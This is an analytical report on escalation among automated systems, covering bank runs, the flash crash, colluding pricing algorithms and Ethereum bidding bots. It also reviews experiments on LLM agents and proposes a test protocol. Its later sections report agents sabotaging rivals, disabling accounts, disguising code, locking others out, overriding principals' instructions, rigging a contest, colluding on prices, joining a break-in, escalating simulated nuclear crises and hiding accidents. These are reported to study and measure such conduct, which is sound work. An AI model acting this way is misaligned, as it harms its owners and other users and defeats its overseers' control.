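*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models how investors decide whether to get out of a falling market. Each investor either runs, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or stays. Running is worth 0. Staying costs c, for example to finance a position, and earns b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ, the resilience of the financial system.

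If b is 5 and c is 2, staying is worth 3 without a crisis and −2 with one. The gain from running is −3 when too few others run to cause a crisis and +2 when enough do, so running is a strategic complement.

Investors in the model don't know θ exactly. As in the global games described earlier, an investor who is undecided between running and staying acts as if the share of investors who run were equally likely to be anything from none to all. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then θ, so staying is worth 5θ − 2 on average. This is zero when θ is 0.4, or c/b in general. A system with resilience below 0.4 collapses, even if its resilience is 0.35 and it could survive losing a third of its investors.

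The threshold can move quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that banks and funds seek profit on most days but put survival first under stress. If stress raised the cost of staying from 2 to 3, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and a system with an unchanged resilience of 0.5 would go from safe to doomed.

This is complementarity without reaction, because everyone chooses at the same time.

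### What AI changes in a run

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to have more precise information than human investors, to share more of it and to act faster. Each of these affects a run differently.

More precise information leaves the threshold at 0.4 but makes the run more sudden. This table shows the model's results when investors' estimates of θ are off by up to 0.1 and when they are off by up to 0.01.

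| Resilience of the system | Share who run, errors up to 0.1 | Share who run, errors up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% |

At a resilience of 0.45, the system survives in both cases, but 15% of investors in the less informed market leave needlessly. More precise information therefore steadies a market after a small shock, but after a larger one it leads nearly everybody to leave at once. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce day-to-day price swings while making extreme events worse. A regulator would also lose the early warning that a gradual rise in withdrawals gives.

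Shared information can bring back several equilibria, as public signals can in other global games. If all investors see the same accurate figure of 0.6, they might all stay or all run, whereas they would all have stayed if each had a slightly different private estimate. Banks often buy data from the same few vendors, and may settle on similar AI models because those models work well. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small piece of coordinated misinformation could then start a real crisis. For example, if a corrupted data feed reported a resilience of 0.45 as 0.35 to every system, all of them would run and the market would collapse.

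Speed raises the threshold itself. Suppose human investors who try to run get out in time with probability p, while AI investors always do. If a share μ of investors are AI systems, the threshold becomes

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With p at one half, a market of humans collapses when its resilience is below 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.3 if half the investors are AI systems and to 0.4 if all of them are. If resilience were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, replacing all the humans with AI systems would raise the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%. But humans who could always get out in time would also have a threshold of 0.4, so the added danger comes from easier exit. Any fast trading program, even a simple one, would create the same danger.

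Danielsson and Uthemann don't test the model on data. They also doubt that AI's information would be good in a crisis, because each crisis unfolds differently and a system trained on past ones may not recognise the next. If so, the benefit of precise information would disappear when it mattered most, while the effects of speed and shared data would remain.

An automatic response can also calm a run. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit to lending facilities that start without human approval, since a committee may be too slow. In the example, an investor who stays in a crisis loses 2. If such a facility cut that loss to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. The International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the European Central Bank published reports on AI and financial stability in 2024, as did the Bank of England in 2025. Danielsson and Uthemann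 take these reports as a sign that authorities recognize the problem, but think most still prefer to move slowly.

### The 2010 flash crash

Sudden automated selling hit American markets on 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of every trade in E-mini futures, the market where the crash began. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index and were then worth about $50,000 each.

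A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other buyers and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts at first.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the fund, the high-frequency traders and others pushed the futures down about 3% by selling, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The high-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

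By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange. The drop set off an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then climbed more than 40 points. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.

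The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

At least two reactions could have driven the fall. The fund's program sold faster when other traders passed contracts among themselves faster, because it responded to volume. If they added 10,000 contracts to a minute's volume, it would aim to sell another 900. This feedback loop grows only if each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading, because 0.09 × 11 is roughly 1. That seems possible, since the high-frequency traders were trading about 135 contracts for each one they kept, but the figures don't show how many of those trades involved the fund's contracts.

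The other reaction came from stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order, much as each rioter in Granovetter's crowd set off the next. The exchange built its safeguard to interrupt such cascades.

Complementarity may also have played a part. A trader who buys in a falling market needs somebody to sell to later, so each buyer that leaves gives the others more reason to leave. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. But the intermediaries would have reached their risk limits even if each had ignored the others, so the case is clear evidence of reaction and weaker evidence of complementarity.

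People still dispute the cause of the crash. The official report starts with the fund, but the data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen later found that half of its orders were designed to do so. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares may have broken down. Another group found that signs of unusual trading appeared hours before the crash.

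Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. A firm monitoring its own program for unusual behaviour would probably have found nothing wrong that afternoon, because the program was following its normal rule in a market where that rule had become harmful.

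The recovery after the pause suggests that much of the final drop came from programs responding to each other, since the value of American companies presumably hadn't changed in five seconds. But the price might have been about to recover anyway, and one episode isn't enough to rule that out.

### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

Nobody was retaliating in the flash crash. Retaliation is easier to find among sellers that compete on price, where a price cut is the aggressive act.

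In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. The price that would maximise their joint profit was about 1.92. This table shows one firm's profit in a single period, calculated from the model's demand formula and multiplied by 100.

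| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.92** | 34 | 12 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 37 | 22 |

A firm gains about 3 by cutting its price if its rival keeps its price high, and about 10 if the rival cuts too. Price cuts are therefore strategic complements, and since a firm gains by cutting in both cases, this is also a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that met only once would both cut their prices, which would benefit their customers.

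A program called a Q-learner set each firm's price. It used a table to estimate how well each of 15 possible prices would do after each of the 225 possible combinations of the two firms' previous prices. It began by trying prices largely at random, updated the table after each result and experimented less over time. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

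After hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs settled on high prices. The firms' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum, depending on how the programs learned.

To find out why the prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both programs then raised their prices, usually back to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut first ended up worse off than if it had not cut.

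The size of the reply hardly depended on the size of the original price cut. A 2% cut drew a reply nearly six times as large, while a 20% cut drew one about two thirds as large. For small cuts, the reaction slope was far above 1, but no spiral followed because the programs went back to high prices afterwards. The slope alone would have greatly overstated the danger these programs posed to each other.

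Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish rivals, and they priced close to the competitive level. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit. Both results are what we would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices high.

Like Green and Porter's cartel, these programs punish for a while and then stop. They never learned to punish forever, because one of them would eventually have cut its price as an experiment and locked them both into endless punishment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) raises the same objection to permanent punishment, since real competitors also experiment and make mistakes.

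The profits in this case show complementarity, and the punishment shows reaction. The case also shows that peace between two parties can harm a third, because customers pay more when the sellers avoid a price war. Anyone asked to approve a system that reduces conflict should therefore also ask who benefits from the conflict.

### Whether the punishment works on a new rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same pattern. A firm forced to cut its price earned about 3.5 extra in that period, on the scale of the table above, and lost about 21 later. But when they turned off the learning and examined the finished programs more closely, they concluded that the apparent punishment wasn't a deterrent.

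They first forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program dropped its price, much as it did after a cut. A similar response therefore followed both an attack and a peace offering. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to high levels after any disturbance, not just after one program cheated.

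They then paired programs that had never met. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes joint profit, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped the programs' partners, but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell sharply, then partly recovered after tens of thousands more periods.

The programs were also bad at recognising real punishment. When they faced an opponent that would cooperate until it was undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.

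Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable way to exploit each program. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment, but the best long-run plan raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because neither had found that plan. In a small check with training closer to the original, the gain from the best plan was 10.4%.

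The two papers mostly agree on what the programs did but disagree on what it means. Calvano and colleagues point out that after a small forced price cut, both prices fall below the level of that cut before recovering, which they argue wouldn't happen if the system were merely returning to its resting point. That does look like punishment, but the programs respond identically to a price rise, which is hard to reconcile with a rule for deterring cheats. The newer tests provide stronger evidence, because a punishment that leaves a profitable attack open will fail against any rival that looks for one.

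The same tests would be useful for an automated responder. If a vendor showed that its product punishes an attack and then stands down, that would not be enough to prove deterrence. The buyer should also check how the product responds to a conciliatory move, how it behaves with systems it didn't train with, and whether an attacker could gain from something less obvious than a single strike.

How far the results apply to commercial software is uncertain. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* argues that a program trained against copies of itself learns strategies that work against many kinds of opponent. The collapse in cooperation between programs that hadn't trained together is evidence against this for simple Q-learners, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso didn't test more advanced ones. Giving the programs more prices to choose from also weakened cooperation. With 200 prices instead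 of 15, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on the same scale.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion is more likely when a pricing program can see and respond to a rival's current price, and that random variation in when programs update their prices can reduce it. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that differences in sellers' pricing technology can increase collusion.

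*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations that found profit margins rose in areas with only two stations when both adopted pricing algorithms. The higher margins are consistent with the programs having learned to cooperate, but margins would look the same whether the programs punished price cuts or never tried cutting prices.

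### Bidding wars between trading bots

The pricing programs competed in a simulation, whereas rival bots on Ethereum, a public network for digital money and automated contracts, competed for real money. For *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded the bots' bids for nine months.

Ethereum processed transactions in batches, which arrived at random intervals averaging about 15 seconds. Transactions that offered higher fees usually went first. If somebody made a pricing mistake on an exchange, the first bot to trade against it took the whole profit, so bots competed by raising their fees. Everyone could see the fees offered, and a bot could raise its own at any time before the batch was complete.

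In one case from November 2018, somebody offered to buy tokens at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error. Trading against the offer was worth about $267. Two bots made 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds, raising the fee rate they offered from about 25 to 8,856. The network accepted a bid of 134, made after about five seconds, so the winner paid only about $5.

The published bids fit two simple rules. One bot always raised its own last bid by 15%, and the other always bid 0.2% more than its rival. This resembles the two booksellers on Amazon, except that the first bot may not have been reacting to the other. Daian and colleagues found that some bots raised their bids on a fixed schedule without looking at anyone else's. If the first bot was one of these, it would have reached 8,856 even with no rival. If it raised its bid only when it had been outbid, the two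 bots were driving each other's bids up. Running the first bot with no other bidders would distinguish the two cases.

The losing bot also had to pay, because its failed transaction still used some of the network's computing power. This created complementarity. Suppose the last bids had counted and each bot had used as much computing power as it did in the accepted transactions. The bot that bid 8,856 had previously bid 7,701, just below its rival. Staying at 7,701 and losing would have cost it about $87, while winning at 8,856 would have cost $339 for a prize of $267, a net loss of $72. Its best response would therefore have been to pay more than the prize was worth, but only because its rival had bid so much.

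The bots usually avoided such losses. Across about 139,000 opportunities, many of them uncontested, the winner kept a median of 65% of the revenue. Daian and colleagues suggest that the bots were gradually moving towards cooperation. In their model, two bots can take turns raising the bid by the smallest amount allowed. If one bid too early or too much, the other would respond with a bid that wiped out all the profit. This threat makes it worthwhile to keep bids low, which reduces the fees collected by the miners, who ran the network.

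Over time, most raises did settle near 12.5%, the minimum that the most common network software accepted. But a bot simply minimizing its costs would also have learned to make small raises, so this is weak evidence that the threat kept raises small.

Imitation helped bring in the bots. In 2017, some of the same researchers published an estimate that a bot could make about $2,500 a day from such trades. Most of the profitable bots they later observed appeared shortly afterwards and soon outperformed the researchers' own.

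Daian and colleagues also analyzed the case where each bot must submit a single secret bid. Each would offer almost the full value of the prize, since anyone who offered less would lose to a slightly higher bid. With $267 at stake, the winner would pay nearly $267 instead of $5. The researchers expected secret bids to become normal on proof-of-stake networks, where batches arrive at predictable times and bots can know in advance who will assemble them. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in 2022.

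If the prediction is right, the new format ends the public bidding wars but leaves the bots with less money than the wars did. The bots can no longer respond to each other's bids, so they lose the threat of retaliation that had kept bids low. The number of hostile moves is therefore a poor measure of how much the parties lose in a conflict.

### The race for speed

The Ethereum bots and the high-frequency traders also compete on speed. A trader who posts an offer to buy or sell needs time to change it when news arrives, and a faster rival can trade against the outdated offer first. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Budish, Cramton and Shim as one source of this theory, and their own data fit it. In the three days before the flash crash, after a second in which high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following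 20.

Whether one firm's investment in speed gives the others more reason to invest, as the common term "arms race" implies, depends on how much a firm loses by being slow. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a day at equal speed. If one buys a faster connection, it takes 5 a day from the other by trading against that firm's outdated offers. The slower firm may also lose another 4 a day in ordinary business because it has to post less attractive prices to protect itself. The table shows a firm's daily gain from buying the connection.

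| What the slower firm loses | Cost of the connection | Gain if the rival is slow | Gain if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to the rival | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| 5 to the rival | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 to the rival and 4 in business | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| 5 to the rival and 4 in business | 6 | −1 | +3 |

In the top row, both firms buy the connection and each ends up with 7 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma without complementarity, because what one firm wins the other loses. If the connection cost 6, neither firm would buy it.

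The lost business creates complementarity, because a firm then loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. In the bottom row, a firm would stay slow if it were sure its rival would too, but it does better to buy if it thinks the rival is more than 25% likely to buy. The race can therefore continue at a cost that would have ended it without the lost business.

For firms that only trade against other people's outdated offers, speed can be a strategic substitute, meaning that each firm that becomes fast reduces the gain to the next. If such offers are worth 12 a day in total and a fast connection costs 3 a day, one fast firm makes a profit of 9, but four that share the offers equally only break even. The pressure to keep up falls mainly on firms that post their own offers.

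Daian and colleagues found that the bots' delays in the Ethereum records fell steadily and substantially, but the records don't show why. The bots may have been responding to each other's speed, though cheaper or better network connections would also have shortened the delays.

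## Testing how AI agents respond to being obstructed or attacked

Trading and pricing programs follow rules that were written by people or learned in training and stored in a table, so an analyst can often read the rule or work it out from past prices. An AI agent built on a language model decides at each step what to do next, with no such rule to read, and acts through ordinary software tools. Testers therefore have to obstruct the agent and record what it does to learn how it retaliates.

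### Three agents and one program

Anthropic ran the most direct test so far. It gave three copies of one model the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, and told each copy to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model it tested. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

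The three instructions were incompatible, so an agent that installed its own version undid another agent's work. Nobody had told the agents to be hostile, but with every model they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own.

The interference was real, and an agent could blame the right party for it and still be wrong about the motive. This error differs from a false alarm or a misattribution, and closely matches the one in Jervis's spiral model.

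The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents disabled each other's accounts, disguised hostile code as another agent's, and wrote programs that kept shutting down rival work. The disguised code could lead an agent to blame the wrong attacker. The programs responded automatically, so part of the dispute was now between scripts, which couldn't reconsider as the agents could have.

### How the conflicts ended

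Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce, which puts the true rate for this set-up at 94% or more. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

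Truces tended to begin when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. Agents then left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic attributes the poor record of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 count as truces even though one agent had won by force before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. On a payments system, most of the damage could happen during the lockout. Anthropic found that its more capable models weren't always better at coordinating and could take forceful action more quickly.

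The reasoning behind a lockout could sound responsible. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone. An instruction to avoid harm might not prevent a lockout if the agent judges the lockout to be the lesser harm.

Some of the truces also had drawbacks. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which of their three languages produced the fastest program, and the losers gave way. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably let Rust win. Two of the three instructions had to fail in any case, but the agents chose which ones without asking the people who had given them.

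### Group failures without retaliation

Groups of agents can also do badly when none is responding to an attack. In the run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment that produced 2.4 million requests, only about one in 20,500 succeeded. The agents were crowding a shared system, as in a race, and none aimed a request at a rival. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on common procedures might help, depending on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

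In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's reward. If they all first defected in the same round, no agent's first defection can have provoked another's. Someone who saw only the low scores could mistake this for a feud like the one that a single error starts between two tit-for-tat players.

Anthropic's pricing game had the opposite result. Three to eight agents with identical costs competed for the same customers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching could deter price cuts, since a seller gains little from a cut that its rivals copy at once. Researchers exposed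 apparent punishment in simpler pricing algorithms by forcing one algorithm to cut its price, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this with its agents.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents joined a break-in that other agents were already carrying out. Hugging Face had done nothing to them, so the incident is evidence about how agents join an attack, not how they retaliate.

### Simulated nuclear crises

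Most other experiments put language models in charge of countries. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents led invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but the finding prompted tests of newer ones.

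In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced a non-binding intention and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, and this action made up about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. After nuclear use, the rate was 18% in the main text and 14% in the appendix.

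Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures for explicit nuclear threats don't fully support this. Opponents backed down after 27% of them, but the other 73% includes cases where the opponent carried on as before. Those cases imply a reaction slope of zero, not the positive slope that counter-escalation would imply. Payne also doesn't compare these threats with milder moves. If opponents backed down just as often after milder moves, the nuclear threats made no difference.

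The accidents in Payne's game are more informative. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the model intended, and only that model learned that this was an accident. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility, and opponents read the accidents as deliberate. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action that an accident then escalated. A forgiving rule that relies on each side admitting its mistakes would have failed in all 18 games.

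GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four matches against other models. With one, it used them every time and won six of eight. The two sets of games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

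Escalation also depended on the opponent. In a scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats to destroy cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 playing itself played 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. These were single games, but they fit the earlier point that escalation depends on both sides' slopes.

### Why the crisis games favour escalation

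In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins. A model that concedes while its rival escalates therefore loses territory, so refusing to concede may just be sensible play. The game also rewarded using a tactical nuclear weapon, whether or not the models worked this out, because threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one had been used.

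The storylines also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would cost the country its allies. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A human player with those instructions might also have escalated.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had no scoring or live opponent. It asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, but actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers.

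Repetition could explain a good part of the difference between that result and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The scoring, the storylines, the reactions between players and the choice of models would have to explain the rest.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers varied between runs and with details of the prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Asking the models to advise North Korea instead of the United States raised the share of nuclear choices from 10% to 31%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised it by up to 8 percentage points, depending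 on the model.

The fixed list of answers may also have affected the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. The models then usually proposed combining listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A test that offers only attack or restraint can't detect conditional responses like these, even though a retaliation rule is made up of conditions.

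### First strikes in a simpler game

Agents can't retaliate in Chupilkin's experiments, because a game ends as soon as anyone attacks, but the results do show how expecting an attack affects them. He ran 80 games of each of four versions: the basic two-player game, the version with public messages, one with three players, and one in which the agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds. The last column of this table is calculated from his counts of how many agents attacked.

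| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 49% |
| Two agents with public messages | 42.5% | 26% |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% |
| Two agents, ten rounds announced | 100% | 83% |

With three agents, more games would end in an attack even if each agent were no more aggressive than before, because any one of them can end the game. The last column is therefore better evidence that a third agent made the others more aggressive. Strategic complements would produce this effect if each agent feared being struck first, and the agents' written reasoning mentioned such fears slightly more often. But an agent might also attack more often because it expected the game to end soon anyway.

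In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before anyone had provoked an attack. Anthropic's Sonnet model never attacked in the basic game or in the version with messages, but at least one copy of it attacked in 30% of the three-player games and in every game with an announced end. Like GPT-5.2 in the crisis games, Sonnet could have passed a test that used only one version of the game.

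### What the results say about agents in use

Anthropic, Chupilkin, and Rivera and colleagues all used copies of a single model within each run. Only Payne mostly paired different models, in 18 of his 21 games. Copies may find it unusually easy to agree on a truce, because a proposal from one is likely to appeal to the others. An owner therefore can't infer from the 98% figure how Mythos 5 would fare against Sonnet 4.6. If a more aggressive rival locks an agent out in the first hour, the agent can't propose the truce it would have offered in the second.

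Role-play is a bigger problem in the crisis games. Payne gave each model a profile of the leader it would play, and one leader was cunning, unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini described its own style as intuitive with bravado, it was repeating its profile almost word for word. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. That is a fair defence of his comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that any of them would be as aggressive without a profile.

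Anthropic's agents had an ordinary programming job and working tools, so their behaviour is better evidence about agents in commercial use. But the task guaranteed a conflict, so the test shows how agents respond when their instructions conflict, not how often that happens. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which many owners would not allow.

None of these studies measured a reaction slope, because they changed the model, the storyline or the rules but never varied the hostility an agent met while holding everything else constant. Anthropic's contest would have looked similar if each agent had sabotaged its neighbours regardless of what they did. Nor did any of them measure whether sabotage benefited an agent more when its rivals used it too. The results show that agents can fall into damaging conflict and that some get out of it, but not whether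 the conflict grew through reaction, complementarity or a shared tendency to sabotage anything in the way.

### A protocol for measuring the slope

A developer or buyer could measure the slope by adapting Anthropic's task. The agent under test shares the machine with a script instead of other agents. The script destroys a fixed amount of the agent's work each hour, whatever the agent does, and the tester sets that amount at random for each run. Since the script never reacts, any connection between how much it destroys and how hostile the agent becomes must come from the agent. The test runs on a network with no outside connection.

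For each run, the tester records what set off the agent's response, whom it hit, how much damage it did and how soon it came. These records should cover the agent's actions, not its announcements. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at medium levels they went further than announced 70% of the time.

The test needs to measure both sides' hostility in the same unit, such as minutes of work destroyed per hour. The script can run a simple task of its own so that the agent has something to damage. This table shows invented results for one agent.

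| Work the script destroys | Work the agent destroys | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 44 | 1.5 |

If the response changes evenly between rows, two copies of this agent would settle down after a small disturbance, each destroying less than 2 minutes of work an hour. The tipping point is at 32 minutes, where each copy destroys exactly as much as it loses. Beyond that, they would escalate until neither got any work done. A straight line through all five rows is misleading here, because its slope of 1.1 suggests that the copies would escalate after any disturbance. The first row is useful because an agent that destroys a lot of work when nobody has touched its own isn't retaliating.

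One run at each level would be nearly useless because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose the agent's response typically varies by 10 minutes from run to run. With 30 runs at each of the two highest levels, the slope between them would have a margin of error of about ±0.25. With 120 runs at each, as in Anthropic's study, the margin would be ±0.13, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 190 runs. If the slope is near the danger point, the extra runs are worth the money.

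#### Measuring the gain from aggression

The slope measures what the agent does, so to find out whether aggression benefits the agent, the tester has to control the agent's side as well. In half the runs, the test bed blocks every means of sabotage. In the other half, a second script sabotages the rival on the agent's behalf. The agent's score is the share of its task that it finishes. The figures here are again invented.

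| | Rival restrained | Rival aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's side restrained** | 90% | 20% |
| **Agent's side aggressive** | 80% | 45% |

Compared with holding back, sabotage lowers the agent's score by 10 points if its rival is restrained and raises it by 25 if its rival is aggressive. The actions are therefore strategic complements, meaning that aggression by one agent makes aggression more worthwhile for the other. Sabotage has the higher expected score when the probability that the rival is aggressive exceeds 10 / (10 + 25), or about 29%.

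The owner's payoffs may differ from the agent's score. If sabotage exposes the owner to legal claims worth 30 points, the owner's gains from sabotage become −40 and −5. The actions are still complements, but sabotage always leaves the owner worse off. If the agent still responds with a steep slope, its retaliation is against its owner's interests, and changing the payoffs between firms might not stop it.

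#### Adding false alarms

Some runs should include a simulated disk fault that destroys the agent's work, with no rival involved. If the agent responds to losing 10 minutes of work in the same way whether the cause was a fault or an attack, it isn't telling them apart. The test is fair only if the agent could have found out the cause, so it should have access to two logs that sometimes disagree.

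Anthropic used a similar design to test whether agents notice lies. An agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. It could catch the liar only by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that can't spot an unreliable source in peaceful conditions will probably do no better during a conflict.

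The tester should also let the agent's own tools accidentally damage the rival's work, and measure how often the agent reports the accident to the other side. Payne's models never reported their accidents.

#### Mixing models and ending the provocation

Next, the tester replaces the script with real agents. The measured slopes should predict which combinations escalate. If they don't, the agents are probably responding to something the script lacked, such as messages or signs of a motive. Five models can form 35 groups of three, including groups that use the same model more than once. Running each group 120 times, at four hours a run, would take 16,800 hours, so the tester could begin with the combinations that look most dangerous from the slopes. Each of those needs runs with and without a deadline, and with and without a way to send messages, because restraint in one condition has not reliably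 predicted restraint in another.

The last measurement is whether the agent returns to restraint. The script attacks for two hours and then stops, and the tester records how long the agent's hostility takes to fall to the level seen in runs without an attack. The tester also has to look for programs the agent left running, since an agent can apologize while a script it started earlier is still shutting down its rival's work. In other runs, the attacking script restores what it destroyed, to test whether the agent treats the repair as another attack. These runs are needed because the simple pricing programs reacted to a rival's price rise much as they did to a price cut, and an agent that made the same error would prolong a conflict its rival was trying to end.

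## Choosing and testing measures that damp escalation

A firm that has tested how its responder reacts can decide what to change. It can make each response smaller, make aggression less attractive, or reduce errors and slow the exchange. It can also seek an agreement with the other side. Most of these measures reduce deterrence to some extent, so the firm needs to know how much each one reduces it.

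### Smaller responses

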